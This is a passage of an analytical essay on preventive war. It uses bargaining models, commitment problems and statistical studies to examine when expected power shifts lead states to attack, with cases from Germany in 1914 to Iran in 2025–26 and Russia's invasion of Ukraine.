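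Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, killing senior commanders and nuclear scientists and bombing nuclear and military sites. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later. The International Atomic Energy Agency had reported in late May that Iran held about 409 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said on the day of the attack that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and could produce a weapon within a year, perhaps within a few months. He also cited Iran's plans to build many more ballistic missiles.

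But Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told the Senate in March 2025 that American intelligence agencies did not believe Iran was building a nuclear weapon or that its supreme leader had authorised one. The two assessments are partly compatible, because a country can have most of the material for a bomb without having decided to build one. But they imply very different chances that power was about to shift.

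Another explanation is that war with Iran had become less dangerous. In 2024 Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and damaged Iran's air defences. The Syrian government, another Iranian ally, fell that December. Netanyahu said that in November 2024 he had ordered preparations for the attack. In the earlier example of a weapon with an unknown completion date, a yearly chance of completion of about 19 percent justified an attack at a discount factor of 0.95. If war destroys 10 percent of the stakes instead of 20, about 7.5 percent is enough. Israel could therefore have had more reason to attack even if the Iranian programme had not advanced.

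In July 2025, the Pentagon estimated that the bombing had set Iran's nuclear programme back by one to two years, and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency said that Iran could resume some enrichment within months. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing missiles at Israel and at targets in the Gulf states.

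President Trump said that day that Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme and was developing missiles that could soon reach the United States. He also urged Iranians to take over their government, a much broader aim than delaying a weapon. On 2 March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave both a pre-emptive and a preventive reason. He said the United States struck first because it expected Israel to attack and Iran to retaliate against American forces. He also said that within about a year and a half Iran would have so many missiles and drones that nobody could act against it. The second argument concerns a shift in Iran's ability to protect its nuclear programme, which could happen before Iran had a bomb.

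In both years, the attacks came while American and Iranian officials were still negotiating. A commitment problem may have made any deal hard to trust, since Iran could have resumed enrichment later and the United States had abandoned a nuclear agreement in 2018. Israel and the United States may also have wanted more than Iran would ever concede, or preferred to exploit Iran's weakness. The public statements do not show which of these mattered most.

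### Britain, France and German rearmament

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men. In March 1935, Hitler announced conscription and an army of 36 divisions, and a year later he sent troops into the Rhineland, which the treaty had demilitarised. Many people have since argued that Britain and France should have fought then instead of waiting until 1939.

Ripsman and Levy (2008) argue in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time* that by 1936 British leaders thought the balance of power had already shifted in Germany's favour and that British rearmament would reverse the shift by the end of the decade. They reject the idea that these leaders simply misread Hitler. Britain had been declining relative to Germany but expected to start rising, and it makes sense for a state in that position to make concessions and postpone war.

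France had a larger army in 1936, but its generals greatly overestimated the German force in the Rhineland and told the government that driving it out would require mobilising the country. Britain was unwilling to join in. Levy's *Preventive War* cites Scott Silverstone's argument that British leaders doubted force would solve their security problem and feared it would produce an unstable postwar order that many would see as illegitimate. A brief campaign might have expelled the German troops, but Germany would have kept its industry and population, and possibly had a stronger wish for revenge.

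Ripsman and Levy believe British leaders expected to fight Germany eventually. Powell puts more weight on the leaders' uncertainty about Hitler's aims. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, thought this might be the first step in an eastward expansion but warned against jumping to conclusions. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the prime minister that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a government can prepare for a probable war while hoping to avoid it.

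Hitler was also uncertain. On 25 August 1939, he ordered an attack on Poland for the next day but cancelled it less than four hours later, after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. He told his air force commander, Hermann Göring, that he wanted to see whether he could keep Britain out. Powell thinks this uncertainty affected the timing of the war more than whether it would happen. In the summer of 1940, Hitler attacked Britain because he knew it would not accept his terms.

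### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. Some prominent people wanted to use this advantage before it disappeared. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, for example, proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of nuclear weapons. Bas and Coe argue that the United States held back because intelligence estimates put the Soviet bomb several years too late, but this explains only part of American restraint.

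An attack might well have failed to stop the shift in power. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and around 50 a year later. In May 1949, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. Even if bombing had delayed the Soviet weapon, the United States would have had to defeat and occupy an enormous country to prevent it from trying again.

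The United States continued to hold back after the Soviet atomic test, when the shift in power no longer seemed distant. In September 1950, President Truman said in a broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries. That month the air force suspended Orvil Anderson, the general in charge of its war college, after he publicly advocated a preventive attack. Truman's moral objection may have been sincere, but it is hard to separate from the military objection, because a preventive war is easier to reject on principle when it also looks unwinnable.

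### China's nuclear programme in the 1960s

China offered a better military opportunity because its programme depended on a few sites. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to reconstruct the American debate between 1960 and 1964. The National Security Archive (2001) reported that President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing the sites and sending covert paramilitary forces against them. Kennedy's aides and the CIA also discussed preventive action with senior officials from Taiwan.

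In July 1963, Kennedy asked his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out what the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought of ways to limit or prevent China's nuclear development, and whether he would take action or accept American action. Khrushchev showed little interest. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy was seriously proposing a military strike or had nothing specific in mind.

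A State Department study that October predicted a small shift in power rather than the large one Kennedy feared. Robert Johnson, who wrote it, concluded that a Chinese bomb need not restrict how the United States responded to aggression in Asia. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) recounts that he thought even intercontinental missiles would not remove the basic imbalance between the two countries. He expected China to keep probing its neighbours' defences and supporting revolutionary wars, and he recommended no change in policy. According to the National Security Archive, the study described the bomb as militarily useful to China mainly for deterring an attack on its territory.

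In the bargaining model, if a bomb raised China's chance of winning a war against the United States from 0.1 to 0.2, the shift should not cause war, because it is well below the threshold of 0.25. Secretary of State Dean Rusk received the study favourably, but its influence is easy to exaggerate. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They still wanted to explore joint action with the Soviet Union, and they left open the possibility of an attack if fighting with China began for another reason. A presidential election was also two months away. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

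Five years later the Soviet Union considered an attack of its own. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over an island on their border in March 1969, and in August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear facilities. The United States discouraged the idea. China agreed to border talks, which began in October, and the Soviet Union did not attack. Soviet leaders may have been planning a preventive strike, or they may have let the threat become known to push China into talks. Either way, they would have had reason to ask about the American reaction.

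### What separated the two groups

The table summarises what leaders appear to have expected at the time. Several entries are judgements on which historians disagree.

| Case | Expected shift | Could an attack have stopped it? | Expected cost of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | Russian rearmament complete by 1917 | Yes, if Germany won | Moderate if the war was short |
| Japan, 1941 | No oil within about two years and a much larger American navy | No | Very high |
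| Israel and the United States, 2025–26 | Disputed, from months to no decision to build a bomb | It could delay the programme | Lower after 2024 |
| Britain and France, 1936 | Germany ahead, with Britain catching up by about 1940 | Only by controlling Germany | High |
| United States, 1945–49 | Soviet bomb in the early 1950s | Probably only by occupation | Very high |
| United States, 1963–64 | Chinese test within a year or two, with disputed effects | It could delay the programme | Uncertain |
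| Soviet Union, 1969 | A growing Chinese arsenal | It could delay the programme | High, with a risk of a long war |

The losses leaders expected from war are consistent with most of these decisions, but Japan attacked a much stronger country and knew that a long war would probably end in defeat. Japan differed from Britain in 1936 in how it expected to fare if it waited. British leaders thought rearmament would improve their position, while Japanese leaders saw no acceptable way to improve theirs. The United States could also rely on deterrence after losing its nuclear monopoly, so it could accept a Soviet or Chinese bomb without having to give up whatever its rival demanded.

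A declining state may have reason to attack even if it can only delay the shift in power. Suppose it controls the whole territory but will keep only 44% of it once its rival has a weapon that is almost ready. With a discount factor of 0.95, stopping the weapon permanently is worth 11.2 years of full control, while delaying it by two years is worth about 1.1. The state should therefore accept a major war only for a permanent solution, but may still choose a limited strike to delay the weapon. It may then have to repeat the strike, and the rival will probably hide and protect its programme better. The return to war with Iran after eight months fits this pattern, though the second attack had much wider aims.

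Certainty about the shift does not separate the wars fought from those not fought very well either. Russia's rearmament was public, and Japan could count its remaining oil, so the timing of both shifts was clear. But American officials also knew that a Chinese test was close, and they let it happen. They were less sure how much it would matter. In 2025, Israel attacked although American intelligence doubted that Iran had decided to build a weapon. The belief that the shift will be disastrous seems to matter more than certainty about its date.

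Domestic opposition to striking first probably helped restrain Britain in 1936 and the United States after 1945, but democracies do not always face such opposition. Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2025, and the United States did so without a vote in Congress. The United States had also started a preventive war in 2003, when it invaded Iraq.

Domestic politics can also encourage war. Powell models a country in which the governing faction is more likely to stay in power if it fights and wins than if it makes peace. Suppose the country has a 70 percent chance of winning, war destroys 20 percent of the territory's value, and whichever faction governs must give the other a fifth of the country's share. The government has a 50 percent chance of staying in power if it makes peace and a 90 percent chance if it fights and wins. It would need about 83 percent of the territory to prefer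 peace, but its opponent would rather fight than give it more than 76 percent. The two countries therefore fight even though power is not shifting between them. If victory raised the government's chance of staying in power to only 70 percent, it would accept about 69 percent of the territory, and the two countries could settle.

Critics of Netanyahu suspected a political motive because his coalition had survived a vote to dissolve parliament the day before the June attack. The timing is weak evidence, since preparations had begun months earlier. But a leader's political interests and a real fear of decline can both favor war, so it is hard to tell from one case how much each contributed.

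### Why a list of wars is not enough

According to Military Strategy Magazine, shifting power, fear of the future and forceful warnings of disaster have repeatedly tempted states to attack rising rivals since the Peloponnesian War. All three were present in Washington in 1950, but the United States did not attack. Finding them before a war is therefore not enough to show that they caused it, and we also need to know how often they occur when war does not follow.

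Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of rival states, 20 of which go to war, and that 12 of those wars follow a fast shift in power. If 200 pairs experienced a fast shift, war broke out in 6 percent of them and in 1 percent of the other pairs. But if 600 pairs experienced one, the same 20 wars give a rate of 2 percent in both groups, and the speed of the shift makes no difference.

A country can also have the same fear for years without acting on it. In December 1912, Moltke told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came the better, but Germany did not go to war for another year and a half. It had an even better opportunity in 1905, when Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was facing a revolution. Russia's recovery was foreseeable, but Germany stayed at peace.

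Leaders' statements about their motives also vary in reliability. A leader who starts a war can make it look defensive by claiming that the enemy would soon have been too strong, so the speeches of 2025 and 2026 and Bethmann Hollweg's admission in 1918 deserve some suspicion. The Japanese conference records are stronger evidence because the speakers were deciding what to do and did not expect the public to read them. Even so, officials who already wanted war could have cited Japan's decline to persuade the others.

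The wars not fought in this comparison are also unusual, because in each case someone at least considered an attack or later recommended one. Many other states have grown quickly without causing that much alarm, and historians have little reason to write about wars that nobody proposed. Leaving those cases out makes fast shifts in power look more dangerous than they are.

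## What statistical studies of expected power shifts find

Large datasets can include power shifts that did not lead to war, which lists of famous wars leave out. But the theory is about shifts that leaders expected, while most data describe shifts that happened. A preventive war can stop the shift that caused it, so that shift may be missing from the data.

Suppose that in 10 of 100 pairs of rival states, both governments expect one side to become much stronger. In 4 of those 10 pairs, the declining side attacks, wins and stops its rival's growth. The other 90 pairs fight only 1 war. An expected shift led to war 40 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent otherwise. A researcher who counted only the shifts that took place would find 6, all peaceful, and 5 wars among the 94 pairs without a shift. She might conclude that power shifts prevent war.

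### Substitutes for what leaders expected

The simplest proxy for an expected power shift is the recent trend, because people often assume that a trend will continue. In 1990, for example, many Americans expected Japan's rise to continue, and in a survey that year 60 percent of the public and 63 percent of leaders called economic competition from Japan a critical threat. Japan's growth then stalled, the expected shift never came, and the worry faded.

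The same trend can give either side a motive for war, depending on whether it is expected to continue. A state that has been losing ground to a steadily growing rival will expect to lose more. But the Soviet Union after Stalin's purge of the army in the late 1930s, and Iran after its 1979 revolution, seemed only temporarily weakened, so their rivals had reason to attack before they recovered. Other fears do not appear in the figures at all. Before the Crimean War, Britain worried that Russia would take Constantinople, but this had not happened and so could not affect any measure of Russian power.

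Many researchers measure power with an index that combines the size of a country's armed forces, its military spending, its total and urban population, its iron and steel production and its energy use. The index tracks industrial growth and rearmament fairly well, but a country's first atomic bomb would hardly change it. It also leaves out allies. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), Woosang Kim and James Morrow found that a measure of a state's power has to include the support it can expect from allies. Declining states often look for new allies, so a rival may overtake them later than the figures for the two countries suggest.

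Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson addressed the problem more directly in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015). They built a statistical model to predict states' future power and used its predictions in place of leaders' expectations. They found that when a state's expected chance of winning a future war increases, the other state in the pair becomes more likely to start a war against it. This supports the theory's central claim. The study tests the effect of the shift's size, and accounts for its speed only through how far ahead the model looks.

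A statistical forecast may still differ from what a particular government believed. American intelligence expected the Soviet bomb years later than it came, so a researcher using a model that predicted the right date would have wrongly inferred that American leaders feared its imminent arrival. Random errors of this sort usually make an effect look weaker than it is.

The initial likelihood of war also matters. If two rivals have a 0.1 percent chance of going to war in a normal year, and an expected shift doubles that chance, their chance of war over ten years rises from about 1 percent to about 2 percent.

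### A test with observed changes

Williford and Atkinson (2020), in *A Bayesian Forecasting Model of International Conflict*, tried to predict when two states in the Western Hemisphere would begin a new militarised dispute, a category that runs from threats of force to war. They used actual changes in power over a single year. They fitted their model to data from 1816 to 1989 and tested it on the years up to 2001.

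The effect of a change in power was small and very uncertain. A large change multiplies the odds of a new dispute by an estimated 1.13, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.69 to 1.86. From 1990 to 2001 there were 33 new disputes in 3,900 observations, each covering one pair of states for one year, a rate of 0.85 percent. A large change in power would raise that yearly chance to about 0.95 percent, with a plausible range from 0.6 to 1.6 percent. A comparable increase in the number of past disputes would raise it to almost 10 percent.

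This is only weak evidence against the theory. A change over one year is a poor guide to what leaders expected over the next ten, and few great powers have faced each other in the Americas. Most militarised disputes also stop far short of war. Because the period is always one year, a larger change is always a faster one, so the measure cannot separate size from speed.

### Counting wars by motive

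Researchers can avoid measuring power by asking why each war began. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* covers 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 and finds that between 19 and 33 percent were pre-emptive or preventive, with a best estimate of 29 percent, or about 23 wars.

This suggests that fear of a stronger or faster opponent is a common motive for war, though not the usual one. The count leaves out shifts that passed peacefully, so it does not show how likely an expected shift is to lead to war. It also includes pre-emptive wars, which need not involve long-term decline.

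### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes are easier to study because the expected shift has a single, identifiable source. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) collects the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities.

States rarely attack other countries' nuclear programs. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most of these attacks took place during ongoing wars, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway and the Iraqi raids on Iran's Bushehr reactor in the 1980s. Good Authority identifies only two peacetime strikes before the recent attacks on Iran, both by Israel, one against Iraq and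 one against Syria. Israel had already fought several wars against each country.

States were more likely to attack a programme, or to seriously consider doing so, if they had a history of violent conflict with the country that owned it, or if that country was highly autocratic or had very different foreign policy interests. The coefficient for past conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. Fox and colleagues later reproduced the figures from the original data and code, which rules out a calculation error but does not test the result on new cases.

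If the coefficient comes from a logistic model, a common choice for rare events, past conflict multiplies the odds of an attack, or of serious consideration of one, by about 17, with a 95 percent interval of about 2.4 to 124. If the yearly chance without past conflict were 0.1 percent, past conflict would raise it to about 1.7 percent, with an interval of about 0.2 to 11 percent. The data therefore support the direction of the effect much better than its size.

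The same weapon may seem more dangerous in the hands of an old enemy because that enemy is more likely to use it, or to make demands under its protection. The attack on Iran in 2025 is consistent with this finding. Israel and Iran had never fought a full war against each other, but they had bombed each other's territory in 2024.

Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that states will accept substantial costs to stop a programme they find threatening enough. In the bargaining model, by contrast, the cost of war is an important restraint. The finding and the model may be compatible, since a country already at war probably suffers little additional loss by bombing a reactor. Peacetime attacks would be a better test, but there have been very few.

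Fuhrmann and Kreps mainly ask which programmes alarm other countries, so their results provide little evidence about the size or speed of a shift. Bas and Coe come nearer to testing timing, because they compare programmes close to success with more distant ones.

### Why the targets are often weak

In the basic model with very patient states, the shift needed to cause war depends on how destructive war would be, not on which state is stronger at the start. In *Unfair Fights* (2017), Robert Schub argues that the initial balance matters too. Fighting a weak country is usually less destructive than fighting a strong one. The outcome is also more certain, and a government that dislikes risk will accept a larger loss of power before going to war when it cannot tell who would win.

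Suppose a war against a weak country would destroy 5 percent of the stakes and a war between near equals would destroy 30 percent. The threshold for attacking is a shift in the chance of winning of about 0.05 in the first case and 0.43 in the second. A rival should therefore attack the weak country if that country's chance is about to rise from 0.05 to 0.15, even though it would remain weak. The rival of a near equal should not attack if the near equal's chance is about to rise from 0.4 to 0.6, even though this shift is twice as large and reverses their positions.

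In an earlier poster version of the work, Schub tested this on 113 pairs of rivals involving nuclear programmes and 16 shifts in capability between major powers. He used military spending to measure how strong the two sides were at the start. He estimated that the probability of preventive conflict was 16 percent when the balance was fairly even, like that between Egypt and Iraq from 1976 to 2002, and 37 percent when it was very uneven, like that between the United States and Iraq from 1987 to 2000.

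These probabilities are much higher than the 0.85 percent in the Western Hemisphere because Schub included only pairs in which he judged that a shift was anticipated. They don't apply to every pair in which one country is growing faster than the other.

Schub points out that anticipated shifts are not random. A weak country with a powerful enemy has more reason to want nuclear weapons, and that enemy may have more reason to attack it whether or not it builds them. Hostility could then explain both the programme and the attack, and the difference in strength would matter less than it seems.

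He concludes that a rising state is not especially dangerous as it catches up with its rival, and the poster presents this as good news for the United States and China. His data support this conclusion less firmly than the finding about weak countries, because 113 of the 129 cases involve nuclear programmes. The result also concerns the initial balance of power rather than the size of the shift, so a very large shift could still cause war between near equals.

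Kim and Morrow also doubt that overtaking a rival has special importance. They argue that a predictable shift should have the same effect whether it leaves the rising state with 70, 100 or 130 percent of its rival's capabilities. In their model, war becomes possible because the two sides feel differently about the changing risks, since the shift alone gives neither side a reason to fight. The rising state is generally more willing to fight if it accepts risk readily, is unhappy with the existing arrangement and expects the war to cost little.

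### Longer and deadlier wars

An expected shift in power might affect how bad a war is as well as whether it starts. A declining state that fights to stop its rival's growth will be reluctant to accept a peace that lets the growth continue. Wars that begin because two sides disagree about their strength should be easier to end.

The record of 103 wars between states since the Napoleonic Wars fits this expectation. The table shows the wars that a statistical model predicts after small (10th percentile) and large (90th percentile) changes in relative power over the previous ten years. The model controls for terrain, military strategy and several other factors.

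| Predicted outcome | After a small change in power | After a large change in power |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of the war | Under 2 months | About 6 months |
| Chance that it lasts more than a year | About 6% | More than a third |
| Median battle deaths | In the thousands | About 15,000 |
| Chance of more than 100,000 battle deaths | Well under 1% | About 10% |

The chance of a war with more than 100,000 battle deaths therefore rises by at least 9 percentage points, a much larger effect than the median suggests. Large changes in power also make a negotiated end less likely and a quick conquest more likely. This fits the idea that declining states hold out for a decisive victory and take military risks to get one.

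These results hold when the change is measured over five years instead of ten, and with different lists of wars. Without the other factors in the model, the relationship has the same direction but is too weak to rule out chance. The results also rely on the recent trend as the measure, which has the weaknesses described earlier. By this measure, the war between Vietnam and Cambodia followed a large shift, although there is no clear evidence that either side feared decline.

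The comparison includes only wars that happened, so it cannot show whether a shift makes war more likely. It suggests that a war caused by fear of decline would probably be worse than average. Such wars also seem more likely to draw in other countries, which may be threatened by the larger aims or see something to gain from them.

Kim and Morrow give a different reason why shifts in power often come before very large wars. They argue that no state starts a war that it expects to be long and bloody, so the shift can cause only a small war. That war becomes large if other great powers have enough at stake to join. The Thirty Years' War began with a revolt in Bohemia, the First World War with an Austrian attack on Serbia and the Second World War with a German attack on Poland. On this view, the shift is little help in predicting how large the war will become unless we also know the surrounding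 alliances and disputes.

### Too few fast shifts to compare

Researchers have learned more about the size of shifts than about their speed. Schub accounted for the length of each shift only to keep it from distorting his comparison of strong and weak countries. Measuring every change over a fixed period of one, five or ten years does not separate size from speed. To do that, researchers would need to compare shifts of similar size that took different amounts of time.

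The most useful cases, large shifts between great powers completed within ten years, are also the hardest to find. Schub's 16 shifts between major powers include both slow and fast ones. Of the 103 wars in the comparison of war length and deaths, only 14 had a major power on each side. Monteiro and Debs describe large and rapid shifts in economic power as exceedingly rare.

With so few cases, even a careful count gives only a rough estimate of how often power shifts lead to war. If 2 of 16 shifts had led to war, the observed rate would be 12.5 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 38 percent. Dividing the 16 into fast and slow shifts would make the estimates even less precise.

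If slow shifts led to war 10 percent of the time and fast ones 20 percent, a researcher would need about 200 shifts of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Adding nuclear programmes in weaker countries makes the sample larger, but this helps only if a great power responds to a fast-growing equal in much the same way as to a small country building its first bomb.

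## How far bargaining models can predict war

Forecasters have few past cases of fast power shifts to learn from, and theory may not make up for the shortage. A model that explains why one war happened may be of little use for predicting the next, and one critic thinks bargaining theory itself implies that wars are unpredictable.

### What neither side can see

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that information both states share cannot cause a war between them. If a state knows that its rival has a strong army, it will offer the rival more, and the rival will accept. If it doesn't know, it may offer too little, and the rival may fight. War therefore results from mistakes that nobody could foresee without access to both governments' secrets. Gartzke compares this to the stock market, where prices already reflect what investors know, so only unexpected news moves them.

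In Gartzke's example, two states dispute $100 and are equally likely to win a war over it. War would cost state A $20, but A doesn't know what it would cost state B. A makes one demand, which B either accepts or rejects by fighting. Gartzke calculated that the chance of war was 50 percent and concluded that predicting which crises become wars would be about as reliable as guessing.

*Testing War in the Error Term* (Coletta and Gartzke 2003) corrected the calculation by adding A's own cost of war, which makes A more cautious. If B's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $50, A does best to demand $65. B then fights only if its cost is below $15, so the chance of war is 30 percent. If war costs A only $10, the chance rises to 40 percent.

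The corrected example leaves more room for prediction, because the chance of war now depends on the costs of fighting and not only on luck. But Coletta and Gartzke think it also makes the model harder to test. Researchers can rarely measure these costs, so they don't know whether to expect war in 20 or 40 percent of a set of crises. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Democracies may find war more costly than dictatorships do, but if they also face different kinds of opponents, the two effects could cancel out.

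Gartzke thinks bargaining models are better at predicting peace than war. Most pairs of states have no serious dispute or no means of fighting each other, so a researcher can rule them out. Predicting which of the remaining pairs will fight is much harder.

### Does this apply to commitment problems?

Commitment problems can cause war even when neither government has private information, as in the running example. In that case, an outsider with the same figures as the two governments could predict the war.

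Gartzke exempts commitment problems from his conclusion, but he doubts that they cause many wars. If some settlement can end a preventive war, he argues, states that foresee that settlement could agree to it without fighting. If uncertainty prevents them from doing so, uncertainty is the real cause of the war. If no settlement is possible, the war must continue until one side can no longer fight, which should deter most states from starting it.

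This overlooks that a settlement may be safe after a war only because the war destroyed the weapons that made an earlier deal too risky, as in Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model. A very destructive war should deter an attack, but the inefficiency condition already accounts for this. Gartzke may still be right that wars caused by shifts in power are rare, since Powell also doubts that power often shifts enough to cause them.

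A forecaster may also find war hard to predict because she knows less than the governments do. Suppose two very patient governments both know how destructive a war would be, but the forecaster knows only that it would destroy between 15 and 30 percent of the stakes. If the declining side sets the terms, a power shift of 0.3 leads to war when the true figure is below about 23 percent. A forecaster who considers every figure in the range equally likely would put the chance of war at 54 percent, even though neither government is uncertain about anything. She could still be sure that a shift of 0.1 would not cause war and that a shift of 0.5 would.

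### Experts who disagree about who would win

In *Rationalist Explanations for War?* (2000), the political scientist Jonathan Kirshner objected that two sides can disagree about who would win even if neither has any secrets. Military experts often reach different conclusions from the same facts. In a later essay, *Classical Realism in World Politics*, he added that states interpret events through lessons from their own history, and that they would not know what would happen next even if they could read each other's intentions.

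Bargaining theorists reply that a state should become less confident when it sees that its opponent is willing to fight, but they disagree about how much. Slantchev and Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2010) responds to a proof that, in one class of models, optimism on both sides cannot cause war.

If neither side revises its estimate of who would win, the bargaining model can be used to calculate how much disagreement causes war. Suppose the declining side puts the rising side's chance of winning at 0.3, the rising side puts it at 0.6, and war would destroy 20 percent of the territory's value. The declining side will accept no less than 56 percent of the territory and the rising side no less than 48 percent, so no division satisfies both. With losses of 20 percent, this happens whenever the rising side's estimate exceeds the declining side's by more than 0.25,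 which is also how large a shift in power must be to cause war between very patient states.

A smaller disagreement can also cause war when combined with a power shift. Suppose the rising side puts its chance of winning at 0.4 instead of 0.6, and both sides expect that chance to grow by 0.2. The rising side will then demand 0.48 of the territory, leaving the declining side with 0.52, which is less than the 0.56 it expects from fighting now. The declining side therefore attacks. Neither the disagreement nor the shift would have caused war alone, so a forecaster who measured only the shift would have predicted peace.

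Kirshner's objection means that a forecaster also has to know each side's opinion of the balance of power, which may be quite different from the forecaster's own.

### Iraq and the limits of the model

In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, Lake (2010) accepts that Iraq had a real commitment problem in 2003, but argues that bargaining theory leaves out much of what turned this problem into a war. The Bush administration believed Saddam Hussein was uniquely evil, and Saddam could not send a clear signal to several audiences at once. Lake thinks both governments deceived themselves, and that domestic interest groups and the neglected burden of governing Iraq after the war also mattered. He calls for a new theory of war based on how leaders actually behave.

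Lake debated the case with Debs and Monteiro (2013) in *What Caused the Iraq War?*. They describe him as arguing that commitment problems exist everywhere and so cannot explain why the United States invaded Iraq and not North Korea. They reply that the severity of the problem differs. North Korea could do great damage with conventional weapons, and because the United States already had few military options against it, a nuclear weapon would have changed less there than in Iraq. Lake responded that he agreed with them about the difference between the two countries.

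Debs and Monteiro still disagreed with Lake about why the two governments failed to avoid war. Lake asked why Saddam did not prove that he had no weapons programme when an invasion was almost certain. Debs and Monteiro accepted that misperception and Saddam's several audiences contributed, but they did not think either was necessary for war. They pointed out that many American politicians had supported the invasion and that people still disagreed about whether Al Gore would have ordered it as president.

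Lake's point about the burden of occupation is a more serious problem for prediction. Suppose a nuclear weapon would have raised Iraq's chance of winning by 0.2. If American leaders thought war would destroy 5 percent of the stakes, any shift above about 0.05 would have justified an attack. At a more realistic 30 percent, the threshold would have been 0.43, so a forecaster who estimated the burden more accurately than those leaders did would have wrongly predicted peace.

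Lake has criticized the approach but has not abandoned it. In *Paradigm Shift*, Lake and Wan (2025) describe the idea that war is failed bargaining as a paradigm shift in how scholars understand war.

### Finding a commitment problem after every war

One state in a rivalry is nearly always growing faster than the other, and no state can fully bind itself, so after a war a historian can usually find some kind of commitment problem. Gartzke warns of a similar problem with explanations based on information. Once a war has started, researchers may infer from the fighting that a state was determined to fight, and then use this determination to explain the war.

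The danger grows with the number of explanations available. ProMarket's *An Interview with Chris Blattman on Ukraine and Why We Fight* (2023) lists uncertainty, commitment problems, misperceptions and intangible incentives such as vengeance, and says that each can arguably explain part of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Suppose a historian could find signs of each in 60 percent of crises that ended peacefully, independently of the others. She would find at least one in 97 percent of those crises, so finding at least one before a war would mean very little.

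Powell made the same criticism of his own field. He wrote that "commitment problem" becomes a catch-all label that explains nothing if the cases it covers share only the states' inability to commit themselves. His remedy was to look for a few specific mechanisms that could each explain many wars. The inefficiency condition is one of these. A preventive war over a shift that leaders expected to be small would count against it, as would a large, rapid shift that passed peacefully even though war would have destroyed little.

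To use the condition this way, researchers have to estimate the shift and the cost of war without looking at what happened next. Bas and Coe came close by using intelligence estimates of nuclear programmes, and Bell and Johnson by using forecasts of future power. Most accounts of individual wars contain no such estimates, which makes it easy to fit the explanation to the outcome.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

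Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In *Commitment problems and Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, Smith (2024) argues that an expected shift in power helps explain both governments' decisions. On this view, Russia had a reason to fight before Ukraine grew stronger. Smith also argues that this logic exposes flaws in the claim that NATO provoked the invasion.

*Commitment problems and the failure of the Minsk process* (D'Anieri, 2023) applies a similar argument to the earlier agreements meant to end the fighting in eastern Ukraine. D'Anieri regards the commitment problem and the dispute over territory as separate obstacles to peace.

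Others use the same framework but explain the war in Ukraine differently. Brussels School of Governance's *Bargaining with Blood* attributes it to the indivisibility of Ukrainian sovereignty and to poor information about each side's strength and resolve. Johnson (2024), in *The war puzzle revisited*, emphasises Russian overconfidence. *Putin's Preventive War* favours a preventive motive but accepts that historians will debate how much Putin's ideology mattered.

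Wolford's *The bargaining framework and Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (2024) introduces a set of articles on the war and treats the framework as a way to identify possible causes and rule some out. It divides these causes into two types, costly war and costly peace. The framework can also account for some of the domestic politics that Lake missed. De Vogel and Sun's *Crisis bargaining, domestic politics and Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (2024) finds that the structure of Putin's regime removed domestic constraints that would normally make war less likely.

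These articles all appeared after the invasion, so they are poor evidence of what a forecaster could have concluded in 2021. Suppose, for illustration, that she had expected Ukraine's chance of winning a war to rise from 0.1 to 0.3 as its army improved and its ties with the West grew, and had put Russia's discount factor at 0.95. The table uses the bound from the discussion of gradual shifts to show how quickly this rise would have to happen to make war unavoidable.

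| Share of the stakes Russia expected war to destroy | Longest rise that still causes war |
|---|---|
| 5% | 13.2 years |
| 10% | 6.9 years |
| 15% | 1.6 years |
| 20% | No rise is fast enough |

The prediction therefore depends mostly on how destructive Russian leaders thought the war would be. According to Hot Air's *Why Many Underestimated Russia's Invasion Risk* (2025), major news outlets still considered an invasion unlikely hours before it began, because they assumed that sanctions and casualties would deter Putin. The model predicts peace under that assumption, but war if Putin expected the fighting to be short and easy.

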